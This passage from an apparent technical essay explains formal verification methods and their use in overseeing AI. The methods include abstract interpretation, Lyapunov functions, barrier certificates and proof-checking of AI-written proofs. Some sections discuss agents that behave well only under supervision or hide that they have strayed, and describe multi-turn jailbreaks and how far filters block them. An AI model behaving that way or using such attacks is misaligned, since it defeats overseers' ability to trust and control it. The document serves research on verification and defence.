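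Intervals also lose relations between variables. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and the program sets y = x, then divides by x − y + 1. The divisor is always 1. But an interval analysis records only that x and y each lie in [0, 10], so it computes a range of [−9, 11] for the divisor and warns of a possible division by zero.

The remedy is an abstract state that can record relations between variables. *Octagons* record constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, which are enough to express x = y. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* applies them to a loop that moves a counter a up or down by 1 on each pass, while i counts the passes from 1. Intervals give no limit on a, but octagons give 1 − i ≤ a ≤ i − 1, so after m passes the counter is at most m away from where it started. The verifier can therefore bound the counter without predicting which way each step goes.

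Tracking relations among n variables with octagons takes memory proportional to n² and up to n³ steps for each operation, which is about a trillion steps for 10,000 variables. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* therefore applies octagons only within selected groups of variables, which was enough for the family of programs the analyser was built for. Cousot reports that industry uses analysers with few or no false alarms, each specialised to particular properties and kinds of program.

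Some false alarms remain even with octagons. If one branch of a program sets x to 1 and the other sets it to −1, x is never 0. But as *Automatic modular abstractions for template numerical constraints* (2009) points out, intervals, octagons and the more general polyhedra all merge the branches into the range from −1 to 1, which includes 0. The verifier has to keep the two cases separate, and it needs a way to find out which cases matter.

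### Learning from a false alarm

*Counterexample-guided refinement* uses each false alarm to decide which merged states to separate. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) credits the method to Edmund Clarke and his colleagues.

For example, a counter might hold a number from 0 to 7 and start at 0 or 2. Each step adds 2, except that 6 goes to 0 and 7 goes to 1. The verifier has to prove that the counter never reaches 7. Its first abstraction merges 0, 1, 2 and 3 into "low" and merges 4 and 5 into "middle". One abstract state can lead to another if any member of the first leads to any member of the second. Low can therefore lead to middle, and middle can lead to 7 because 5 does, so the verifier raises an alarm.

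The verifier now traces this path in the real counter. The counter goes from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, and only 4 is in the middle. But 4 leads to 6, so the path is *spurious*, meaning that no real run follows it. The abstraction allowed the path because it merged 4, which the counter reaches, with 5, which leads to 7. The verifier separates 4 from 5 and tries again.

The new abstraction still has a path from low to 5 to 7, because 3 leads to 5. This path is spurious too, since neither 0 nor 2 leads to 5. The verifier splits low into {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and now no path from the start reaches 7. The verifier has in effect established that the counter is always even, without being given that property to check.

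In a finite system this loop must end, since each round splits a state, but in the worst case the final model is as large as the original. In an infinite system the loop may go on forever. According to *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009), finding the coarsest split that removes a spurious path is NP-hard when the states are the contents of a computer's memory, so tools rely on rules of thumb to choose splits.

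### A small system that tracks a large one

Merging states is one way to build a *simulation relation*, which pairs real states with model states. Every real starting state must have a partner among the model's starting states. Whenever the real system takes a step from a paired state, the model must have a step from the partner state that leads to a partner of the new state. The model can then match every run of the real system step by step. If the same conditions also hold with the real system and the model swapped, the relation is a *bisimulation*.

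A simplified model that can match every step of the real system may not be enough to prove liveness, the property that something eventually happens, because the model may also allow behaviours the system doesn't have. For example, if the model merges all positive numbers into one state, a countdown can stay positive forever in the model, although every real countdown reaches zero.

Exact matching is usually too strict a requirement when the states are continuous quantities such as temperatures. In 2007 the control theorists Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed *approximate bisimulation*, which allows the observable outputs of paired states to differ by up to a fixed error δ. Each system must still be able to match every step the other takes, so the error never exceeds δ.

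Suppose a cold store's cooling halves its deviation from the target temperature each hour, while doors, lorries and workers shift it by at most 0.1 degrees. A full model of the lorries and workers might need thousands of variables. A small model has only the deviation, which it halves each hour. If the small model's deviation starts within 0.2 degrees of the real one, it stays within 0.2 degrees, because the difference an hour later is at most 0.2/2 + 0.1 = 0.2 degrees. So if the small model never goes more than 3 degrees from the target, the real store never goes more than 3.2 degrees from it, whatever the workers do within the 0.1-degree limit.

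This works because the cooling shrinks old errors as fast as new ones appear. If the deviation didn't halve every hour, the simplified and complex models could drift 10 degrees apart in 100 hours. If it doubled every hour, they could be more than 100 degrees apart after ten.

Errors that multiply like this are characteristic of chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days predict worse than historical averages do. Those averages are still a usable coarse description of the weather, but some chaotic systems have no such description because their statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson argue that if a single neuron's statistics change this way, no simplified model of it will be good enough for emulating a brain, and the modeller must use a finer scale.

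### Merging the states of a random process

A *Markov chain* is a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition for merging a chain's states into blocks. A chain is *lumpable* if, for any two blocks A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B.

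Consider a delivery robot with four states, which the verifier wants to merge into "driving" and "stopped". Each row gives the probabilities for the next minute:

| From | Driving loaded | Driving empty | Charging | Blocked | Total driving | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving loaded | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Driving empty | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Charging | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
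| Blocked | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The rows all differ, but both driving states have a 0.2 chance of leading to a stop, and both stopped states have a 0.4 chance of leading back to driving. We can therefore use a two-state chain with these probabilities to answer every question about driving and stopping exactly. For example, we can calculate from it that the robot spends a third of its time stopped in the long run.

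If the second row is changed to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, an empty robot stops with probability 0.5, while a loaded one still stops with probability 0.2. The merged process is no longer a Markov chain, because the chance of stopping depends on whether the robot is loaded, which the merged model leaves out.

The verifier can still use bounds. The chance of a stop is always between 0.2 and 0.5, and the chance of starting again is always 0.4, so the long-run share of time spent stopped is between 33% and 56%. The full chain gives about 47%, but the bounds would hold for any other pattern of loading and unloading.

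### Shortcuts in automata that seem to have none

Cellular automata are a harder test, because some seem impossible to predict without simulating every step. In the 256 *elementary* automata, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on the current colours of itself and its two neighbours. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for simpler automata that exactly reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the elementary ones.

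One way to simplify a cellular automaton is to group its cells into blocks of N and choose a map P that turns each block into a single coarse cell. One then runs the automaton for N steps from every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks. The attempt succeeds if the middle block's coarse value after the run depends only on the three blocks' coarse values before it. This dependence then defines the rule of a coarse automaton that stays correct forever. If the attempt fails, one can try another P or another N.

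Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and coloured each coarse cell black only if all three cells in its block were black. The resulting coarse automaton is rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink steadily from their edges. A small change to the cells of rule 146 can affect its later evolution without limit in space or time, but if the change leaves the coarse cells as they were, the coarse prediction stays the same.

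They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation and so has no general shortcut. The coarse version of rule 110 is rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. It works because rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. This predicts almost nothing about rule 110, but it is a safety guarantee about a system whose long-run behaviour is undecidable in general. They also found a more informative coarse version of a 14-colour automaton that can carry out any computation. It uses four colours and tracks three kinds of persistent structure in the original.

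Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the systematic search from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. They found 56 new pairings of a rule with a coarse version, but in many of these the coarse version is just rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, rule 255. They found no coarse version for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been unable to coarse-grain, and left open whether one exists.

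So even a system with no shortcut to its exact state can have shortcuts to some coarse features, but the verifier can't choose which ones. There are 65,534 ways to assign each possible block of four cells a single colour, black or white, excluding the two that make every block the same colour. The search returns whichever of these work, and they may not include any that correspond to something the verifier cares about.

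The high success rate also depends on the simplicity of the rules. With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary automata. A block of two cells has four possible contents, so for comparison they drew automata at random from all those with four colours, and could coarse-grain only about one in 16 million. A neural network's weights come from long training on a lot of data, and nothing guarantees that they are as regular as an eight-entry rule table.

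### What a coarse variable must satisfy

For a system whose step is f, all these methods require a coarse description P whose next value, P(f(x)), depends only on its present value, P(x), or at least stays within bounds that depend only on P(x). The detail that P discards may influence the rest of the system to any degree.

In the bank run by an opaque agent, the total balance satisfies this demand perfectly, since its next value equals its present one. Alice's balance satisfies it only weakly, because her next balance can be anything from zero to the bank's total, depending on the agent's plans. Every variable satisfies the demand if the bounds are loose enough, so in practice it matters whether the bounds exclude anything.

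### Is "pursues the assigned task" such a variable?

The overseer of a capable AI agent wants to treat "is pursuing the assigned task" as a coarse variable and prove that it stays true. But two agents can both be working on the task now even though one would abandon it as soon as supervision stopped. Like the loaded and empty robots, they share a coarse state but have different futures. The overseer could refine the variable to give the two kinds of agent different coarse states, but telling them apart requires the detail that the coarse description was supposed to make unnecessary.

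Research on *causal abstraction* tests whether a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network computes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it adds the first two before adding the third. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the activity that supposedly holds the first sum with the activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

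A swap directly tests the demand on coarse variables. If some internal variable represented the assigned task, replacing it should redirect the agent's behaviour, and replacing other details should not. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) cites a search technique that extends the method to large language models, as well as approximate versions of the criterion for algorithms that match a network imperfectly.

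One objection is that the criterion is too easy to meet. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them may be arbitrarily complicated. A complicated enough map can compute the algorithm itself. In one experiment, such maps matched language models with random weights to an algorithm with 100% accuracy, even though the models could not do the task. Researchers can restrict the maps, for instance to linear ones, but then they need a reason to believe that the network stores its variables in that form.

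*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. It adds that the strict definition is all-or-nothing, which makes it awkward to apply to partial explanations. Interchange intervention accuracy is a graded alternative, but an accuracy of 95% doesn't show which cases make up the other 5%. If an agent behaves well only under supervision, the failures could all be in the unsupervised cases.

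Defining the task is also a problem. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) represents a task as a set of input-output pairs, which it treats as a causal model with just two variables. Any network that gives the right outputs for those inputs satisfies this definition, whatever it does on other inputs, but "pursues the assigned task" is meant to cover situations that nobody has listed.

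The evidence from causal abstraction is therefore an estimate, and small errors in it matter over a long task. An agent with a 0.1% chance of straying at each step will probably stray at least once in 1,000 steps. Straying matters less if something brings the agent back, as the cooling does in the cold store. With a 10% chance of returning at each step, the agent would be off task only about 1% of the time. But that figure assumes that an agent hiding the fact that it has strayed is as likely to return as any other.

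## How do invariants and Lyapunov functions replace step-by-step prediction?

A forecast of a long run tends to get worse with every step because small errors add up. Proving an inductive invariant avoids this because the verifier checks only the starting states and one arbitrary step, rather than following a whole run.

### True but not inductive

A property can hold in every run and still fail the check on a single step. Suppose an AI agent has a budget of 100 and can spend it only through two functions:

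```
reserve(x):
    if x < 0 or spent + reserved + x > 100: refuse
    reserved = reserved + x

pay(x):
    if x < 0 or x > reserved: refuse
    reserved = reserved - x
    spent = spent + x
```

`spent` and `reserved` both start at zero, and the claim is that `spent` never exceeds 100. This is true, but it isn't inductive. If `spent` is 90 and `reserved` is 50, the claim holds, yet a call to `pay(50)` raises `spent` to 140. The system never reaches that state, but the claim doesn't exclude it.

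The remedy is to prove the stronger claim that `spent + reserved` is at most 100 and `reserved` is never negative. `reserve` rejects any call that would break the limit. `pay` moves x from `reserved` to `spent`, so the sum stays the same, and it never takes more than `reserved` contains. Every step therefore preserves the stronger claim, which implies that `spent` is at most 100.

The stronger claim is easier to prove because the verifier may assume more about the state before the step. So when an induction fails, the property may still be true, because the verifier may just not have found the right strengthening. Finding it takes a minute in this example, but it is usually the hard part of verifying a large program.

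Like the proof for `transfer`, this one covers every call the agent could make. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala suggests that formal proofs may be the strongest protection against superintelligent systems whose plans nobody can foresee. He adds that the proofs protect people only if the specification blocks the bad behaviour. The budget proof, for example, does not limit what the agent buys.

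### A quantity that always falls

An invariant shows that a system cannot reach certain states. To show that the system eventually reaches a particular state, the verifier needs a quantity that keeps falling, like the number of orders ahead of a given order in the bank's payment queue. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed this method for continuously changing systems in 1892.

Differential equations describe such a system by giving the rate of change of each variable, written x' for a variable x. Suppose the system stays put once it is at the origin, where all the variables are zero. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

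- V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else.
- V grows without limit as the state moves away from the origin in any direction.
- V', the rate at which V changes along a path, is negative everywhere except at the origin.

If such a function exists, every path approaches the origin, wherever it starts. V can only fall, so a path never leaves the region where V is at most its starting value, and the growth condition keeps that region bounded. V also can't level off above zero, because the path would then stay at least some fixed distance from the origin, and everywhere in the region that far out, V falls at no less than some fixed positive rate.

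The verifier gets V' directly from the equations by the chain rule, V' = (∂V/∂x)x' + (∂V/∂y)y', without solving them. Take this system and candidate function:

x' = −x + xy

y' = −y

V = ln(1 + x²) + y²

The variable y shrinks steadily. But x moves away from zero whenever y is above 1, so it isn't obvious that x settles down. The chain rule gives

V' = 2x(−x + xy)/(1 + x²) − 2y².

Now write s for x²/(1 + x²), which is 0 when x is 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. Then

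V' = −2(s − sy + y²) = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Neither term in the square brackets is ever negative, and both are zero only when s and y are zero, which happens only at the origin, so V' is negative everywhere else. V also meets the other two conditions, so every path approaches the origin.

On some of these paths, x grows large before it falls. From x = 1 and y = 10, for example, it climbs to about 810. V still falls throughout, from about 100.7 at the start to 14.4 when x peaks.

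### When polynomials are not enough

Many automatic tools look only for polynomial Lyapunov functions. *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, 2011) proves that the system above has none, although it is stable and its equations are polynomials.

No polynomial can be a Lyapunov function for this system, because x can grow too much along a path. The exact solution, which Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) give in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, shows that a path starting at x = y = k later passes through the point x = e^(k−1), y = 1. For k = 20, x is about 178 million at that point. A Lyapunov function would have to be lower there than at the start. But as k increases, a polynomial's value at the start grows no faster than some power of k, while its value at the later point grows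 exponentially, so for large enough k the later value is higher. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that no ratio of two polynomials works for this system either.

A verifier limited to polynomials will therefore never certify this property, even though it is true. It could instead look for a proof that covers only a bounded region. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a result by the control theorist Matthew Peet that guarantees polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions if paths approach the origin exponentially fast, as they do here.

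One might hope that only systems with such explosive growth cause trouble. In a *homogeneous* system, doubling the state multiplies every rate of change by the same factor, so paths look alike at every scale. Ahmadi conjectured that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a system that is simple to describe by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ:

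r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ)

θ' = r²

In a system studied by Liu and Fitzsimmons, a path circling the origin can move about 34 times farther away during part of a turn, but its distance shrinks by a factor of about 535 over each full turn. The function H = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) proves that the system is stable, because H' = −2r²H, so H decreases along every path away from the origin. No polynomial of any degree can prove this, because none varies sharply enough with direction. Liu and Fitzsimmons checked their proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They also found a ratio of polynomials that works. Ahmadi and El Khadir had already proved that such a ratio exists for every stable homogeneous system.

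### Staying out of a forbidden region

Often the verifier doesn't need the system to settle down, only to keep out of some forbidden region. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, gave a method for this. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that meets these conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every forbidden state.
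- B' is zero or negative in every state and under every allowed disturbance.

Since B starts at or below zero and never rises, the system never reaches a forbidden state. The disturbance can take any value within its stated limits and can change arbitrarily fast.

The condition on B' is hard to meet. In a continuous-time version of the cold store example, the deviation z from the target temperature changes at the rate z' = −z + d, where the disturbance d can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1 degrees an hour. The store starts within 1 degree of the target, and a deviation of 3 degrees or more is forbidden. The natural choice, B = z² − 1, fails the condition because at z = 0.05 and d = 0.1 the deviation is growing, so B rises.

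No other polynomial passes either. Within 0.1 degrees of the target, the disturbance can push the temperature up or down, so B would have to be constant there. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, and a constant B can't separate anything.

B can safely rise as long as it never rises above zero. *Pegasus* (2020), which describes a tool for generating invariants, lists a looser condition that ensures this: B' ≤ λB for some fixed number λ. The cold store meets this condition with λ = −1, because −B − B' = (z − d)² + 1 − d², which is positive for every allowed d. The store therefore stays within 1 degree of the target.

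Loosening the condition too far makes the method unsound. The main theorem in Prajna and Jadbabaie requires B' ≤ 0 only in states where B = 0, and as printed it is false. Suppose x' = 1 and B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where B' = 3x² is also zero, so the condition holds. Yet a path that starts at x = −1, where B is negative, passes through zero and reaches x = 1, where B is positive. Requiring B' to be strictly negative wherever B = 0 repairs the theorem. The stricter conditions listed above, which the paper also gives, are sound.

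The simplest condition would require only that B be positive in the forbidden states and never positive in a state the system can reach. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) explains that nobody can check this condition in general, so the verifier has to use a stronger one that can be checked. The agent's budget needed strengthening for the same reason.

### Bounding the chance of failure

Some random disturbances have no fixed limit, so no barrier can rule out failure with certainty. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) bounds the probability of failure instead. It requires that B is never negative, is at most γ in every starting state, and is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and that its expected value never rises. The probability of reaching a forbidden state is then at most γ. If it were higher, stopping the system when it first reached a forbidden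 state would give B an expected value above γ, which these conditions rule out.

For example, suppose a gambler has 10 coins, every bet in the casino is fair, and nobody lends money. Let B be the number of coins divided by 100. B starts at 0.1 and no bet changes its expected value, so the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 100 coins. This is true of every betting strategy, including ones the verifier would never have thought of, so a cleverer gambler can beat the bound only by finding an unfair bet.

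### How to find the function

Checking that ln(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function took a few lines of algebra, but the algebra doesn't show how anyone found it. According to *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024), systematic methods for finding Lyapunov functions still exist only for a few special cases, 130 years after Lyapunov's theorem.

Checking can be hard too. Deciding whether a polynomial in many variables ever goes negative is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* shows that deciding whether a system of cubic differential equations is stable is also NP-hard.

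*Sum-of-squares programming* gets round this by asking for more than the proof needs. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum efficiently. Take the system x' = −x + y, y' = −x − y³, and try V = ax² + by² with a and b unknown. The chain rule gives

−V' = 2ax² − 2(a − b)xy + 2by⁴.

If a and b differ, the xy term makes this negative at some points near the origin. With a = b = 1, it becomes 2x² + 2y⁴, a sum of squares that is zero only at the origin, so the system is stable.

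Larger problems may have thousands of unknown coefficients. The program writes the polynomial as ZᵀQZ, where Z is a list of products of variables, such as x, y and xy, and Q is a symmetric table of numbers. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that ZᵀQZ is never negative, whatever numbers replace the entries of Z. The average of two valid tables is also valid, so the search is a convex optimisation problem, for which efficient methods exist.

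Prajna and Jadbabaie point out that, for polynomials of fixed degree, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Even so, for a general polynomial of degree 4, Q has about 2,200 distinct entries with 10 variables and about 44 billion with 768.

The search can also miss functions that exist, since some polynomials never go negative but aren't sums of squares. *Converse results on existence of sum of squares Lyapunov functions* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2011) gives a case where the search fails at a fixed degree although a Lyapunov function of that degree exists. It also proves that for homogeneous systems a high enough degree always works if some polynomial Lyapunov function exists. The search for barrier certificates has a similar gap. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) gives conditions that capture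 every polynomial barrier on a bounded region but can miss some on an unbounded one.

A verifier that can check a proposed Lyapunov function can accept one from an untrusted source. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to propose Lyapunov functions as formulas, and it found valid ones. A wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to reject it, and the same is true of an incorrect formal proof written by AI.

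Another approach trains a neural network to be the certificate. Training reduces violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled states, so a separate proof has to cover the states that weren't sampled. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) reports that researchers have trained and verified neural barriers for systems with explicit equations in which the control input enters linearly. Guarantees remain difficult for systems that can be described only through a learned internal representation.

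### The AI as a disturbance

These proofs need known equations, limits on the disturbances and a measurable state, but none of these has to describe the AI. If an AI controls the cold store's doors and lorries, then d is whatever the AI does, and the proof needs only that d stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The store would then stay within 1 degree of its target even if the AI were cleverer than the engineers and determined to spoil the food.

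Something outside the AI has to enforce those limits. Engineers sometimes use a barrier function for this too, overriding the controller whenever its next action would break the barrier condition.

In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model writes barrier functions for a driving controller. Several functions written for the same safety requirement produced the same trajectory of the car's error within its lane in simulation. The guarantee concerns the car's position in its lane, so it doesn't cover anything else the language model might write.

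### Barriers for language models

Proving something about the language model itself is much harder, because the disturbances are whatever users type and the forbidden region is "harmful text", for which nobody has an equation. The model does suit these methods well in one respect, since anyone with its weights can read its internal state exactly and compute what it does next.

Hu and colleagues tried to build a barrier against *multi-turn jailbreaks*, in which a user coaxes a model into a harmful answer over several messages. In one example, a conversation moves from heist films to a plan for a robbery. A separate network turns each message into a list of numbers, and a second network, trained on past conversations, uses these to update a state of 768 numbers. A third network uses this state and the user's next message to predict whether the answer will be harmful. The barrier is the worst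 prediction over all "reasonable" next messages. They prove that the model stays safe if the barrier is negative now and would still be negative after any of those messages.

The proof assumes that the learned equations describe the conversation correctly and that the set of reasonable messages includes whatever an attacker will send. The working system scores each message as it arrives and blocks those that score too high, but it never searches that set. The margins can be thin. In the heist example, it blocks a request scoring 0.0002 and lets through a related one scoring −0.0009, on a scale from −1 to 1.

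If the theorem's assumptions held for real conversations, no attack would succeed. On GPT-4o, the filter cut the success rate of one attack method from 60% to 3.5%, but two others still succeeded 26% and 32.5% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless questions. At its stricter setting, it lowered the score of the small model Llama-3-8B on a general-knowledge test from 66% to 47%.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows that a safety proof about compressed states can hold for the original system only if no unsafe original state maps to a compressed state counted as safe. If a harmless conversation and a harmful one map to the same 768 numbers, those numbers must count as unsafe. Hu and colleagues cannot check whether any harmful conversation maps to a state they count as safe, because they learned the boundary from examples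 that GPT-4o had scored.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) works with the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). A trained classifier b scores this state, with negative scores meaning unsafe. The barrier condition is ∇b·u + αb ≥ 0, where u is the change in the state and α sets the strength of the steering. When the condition fails, the method looks for the smallest correction that makes u satisfy it.

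Their theorem states that the corrected change satisfies this inequality, which is nearly true by construction, since the method chooses u to satisfy it. The theorem also relies on a local approximation in which the steering can move the hidden state in any direction. Even then, the guarantee is weak at the default strength of α = 0.01, because a negative score has to move only about 1% closer to zero per token and could take about 70 tokens to halve. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the classifier being right and covers hidden states, with no strict worst-case guarantee for the text.

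In their experiments on the model Gemma-2-9B, steering cut the average success rate of nine attack methods from 19.5% to zero. The classifier's training data included all nine kinds of attack, though aimed at different harmful requests. An attack that adapts to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time, down from 70%.

Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. On the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. However, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 29% to 77%, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

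## Can a weak checker trust proofs written by a stronger system?

A verifier that can check a Lyapunov function doesn't have to trust whoever proposed it. Many other claims can be checked the same way. An untrusted *prover* searches for a certificate, and a small trusted *checker* accepts or rejects it. The prover can be far more capable than the checker.

### A certificate for each answer

Suppose a manager wants to split the staff into two shifts so that no two people who have quarrelled work together. The manager has a million quarrels on record and asks an AI whether such a split is possible.

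If the answer is yes, the AI provides the split, and a short program checks that the two people in each quarrel are on different shifts. If the answer is no, the AI provides a loop of quarrels among an odd number of people. For example, Ann quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cal, and Cal with Ann. The shifts would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The program only has to check that the number is odd and that each quarrel in the loop is on record.

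Mathematicians call the split a *two-colouring* of a network and the loop an *odd cycle*. Every network has one or the other. To see why, we can put one person on the early shift, everyone who quarrelled with that person on the late shift, anyone still unassigned who quarrelled with those people on the early shift, and so on, starting again with someone new when no one left is connected to the people already assigned. If two people who quarrelled end up on the same shift, we can trace the chain of quarrels back from each of them to the nearest person the chains share. Both chains have an even number of quarrels or both have an odd number, so adding the quarrel between the two people makes an odd loop.

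A *certifying algorithm* supplies a certificate with every answer. Here the check is sound, meaning a dishonest AI can't get a wrong answer accepted, and complete, meaning a competent AI can always justify a right one. The manager can therefore treat a missing certificate as the AI's failure.

With three shifts, a valid split still proves that the answer is yes, but nobody knows a kind of certificate for "no" that is always short and easy to check, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the AI says that it can't find a split or a proof that none exists, the manager can't tell whether the problem is hard or the AI is withholding what it found. Checkers can sometimes settle such claims by questioning the prover, which is the idea behind interactive proofs.

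### Small kernels and proof-carrying code

A formal proof is a certificate that works for a much wider range of claims. Programs called *proof assistants*, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, provide languages in which a proof spells out every step. The proof is checked by the *kernel*, a small part of the program that contains the rules of the logic and little else. One rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". When a proof uses this rule, the kernel compares the formulas symbol by symbol and rejects the proof if they don't match. This check doesn't depend on what A and B mean. The tools that help write the proof don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks everything they produce.

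Mathematicians first used proof assistants on a large scale for theorems whose proofs were too long to check by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, but their proof relied on a computer calculation. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Georges Gonthier's 2005 version of the proof took about 60,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq.

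In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources, under the name *proof-carrying code*. The computer that will run the program, the host, publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only its own memory. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The host then works through the program's instructions and derives a formula that, if true, guarantees the program is safe. If an instruction reads entry i of a table with 100 entries, numbered from 0, the formula includes the claim that i is between 0 and 99 whenever the program reaches that instruction. For a loop, the supplier also provides an invariant, and the formula includes the claim that the invariant is inductive. Finally, the host checks that the attached proof proves the formula.

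The host derives the formula from the program it received, so a proof about some other, harmless program won't match it. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches and the host rejects the program, or the proof still matches and the altered program is safe too. The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program.

For decades the obstacle was the labor of writing proofs, which people usually had to do. *Prediction*, a December 2025 essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof they hallucinate.

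### Proofs that 239 programs never crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest test of this idea on ordinary software. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-verification company, worked on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or feeding it huge numbers of random or mutated inputs. Each library has one or more entry points, small programs that pass the test data to the library's code.

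They turned these tests into statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each statement is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The project took a few weeks. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever cover a tiny fraction of them.

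The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors rather than their source code. The compiler therefore doesn't need to be trusted, because any mistake it made would be in the instructions that the proof covers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for a similar proof about a Linux program for x86 processors.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both put the total at about 180 million lines of proof, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions. If that is typical, 239 programs would need about 143 million lines, which is much closer to the lower count.

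According to OpenNET, attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a reserved block of memory) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude patched the bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired code and don't help people running older versions. Claude could not find proofs for some other entry points.

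The guarantee covers a broad range of inputs but only a narrow set of properties. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would never crash, so it would pass unless an assertion in the test compared the output with the original. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget and a particular model of how Linux behaves. According to OpenNET, they also exclude problems caused by threads, code loaded at runtime and faulty hardware. The proofs don't directly cover the versions of these libraries that most laptops run, because those are compiled for x86 or ARM processors.

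### Proofs about Signal's messages

Three weeks later, Google DeepMind published proofs of much more demanding properties than never crashing, which is fairly easy to state. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal.

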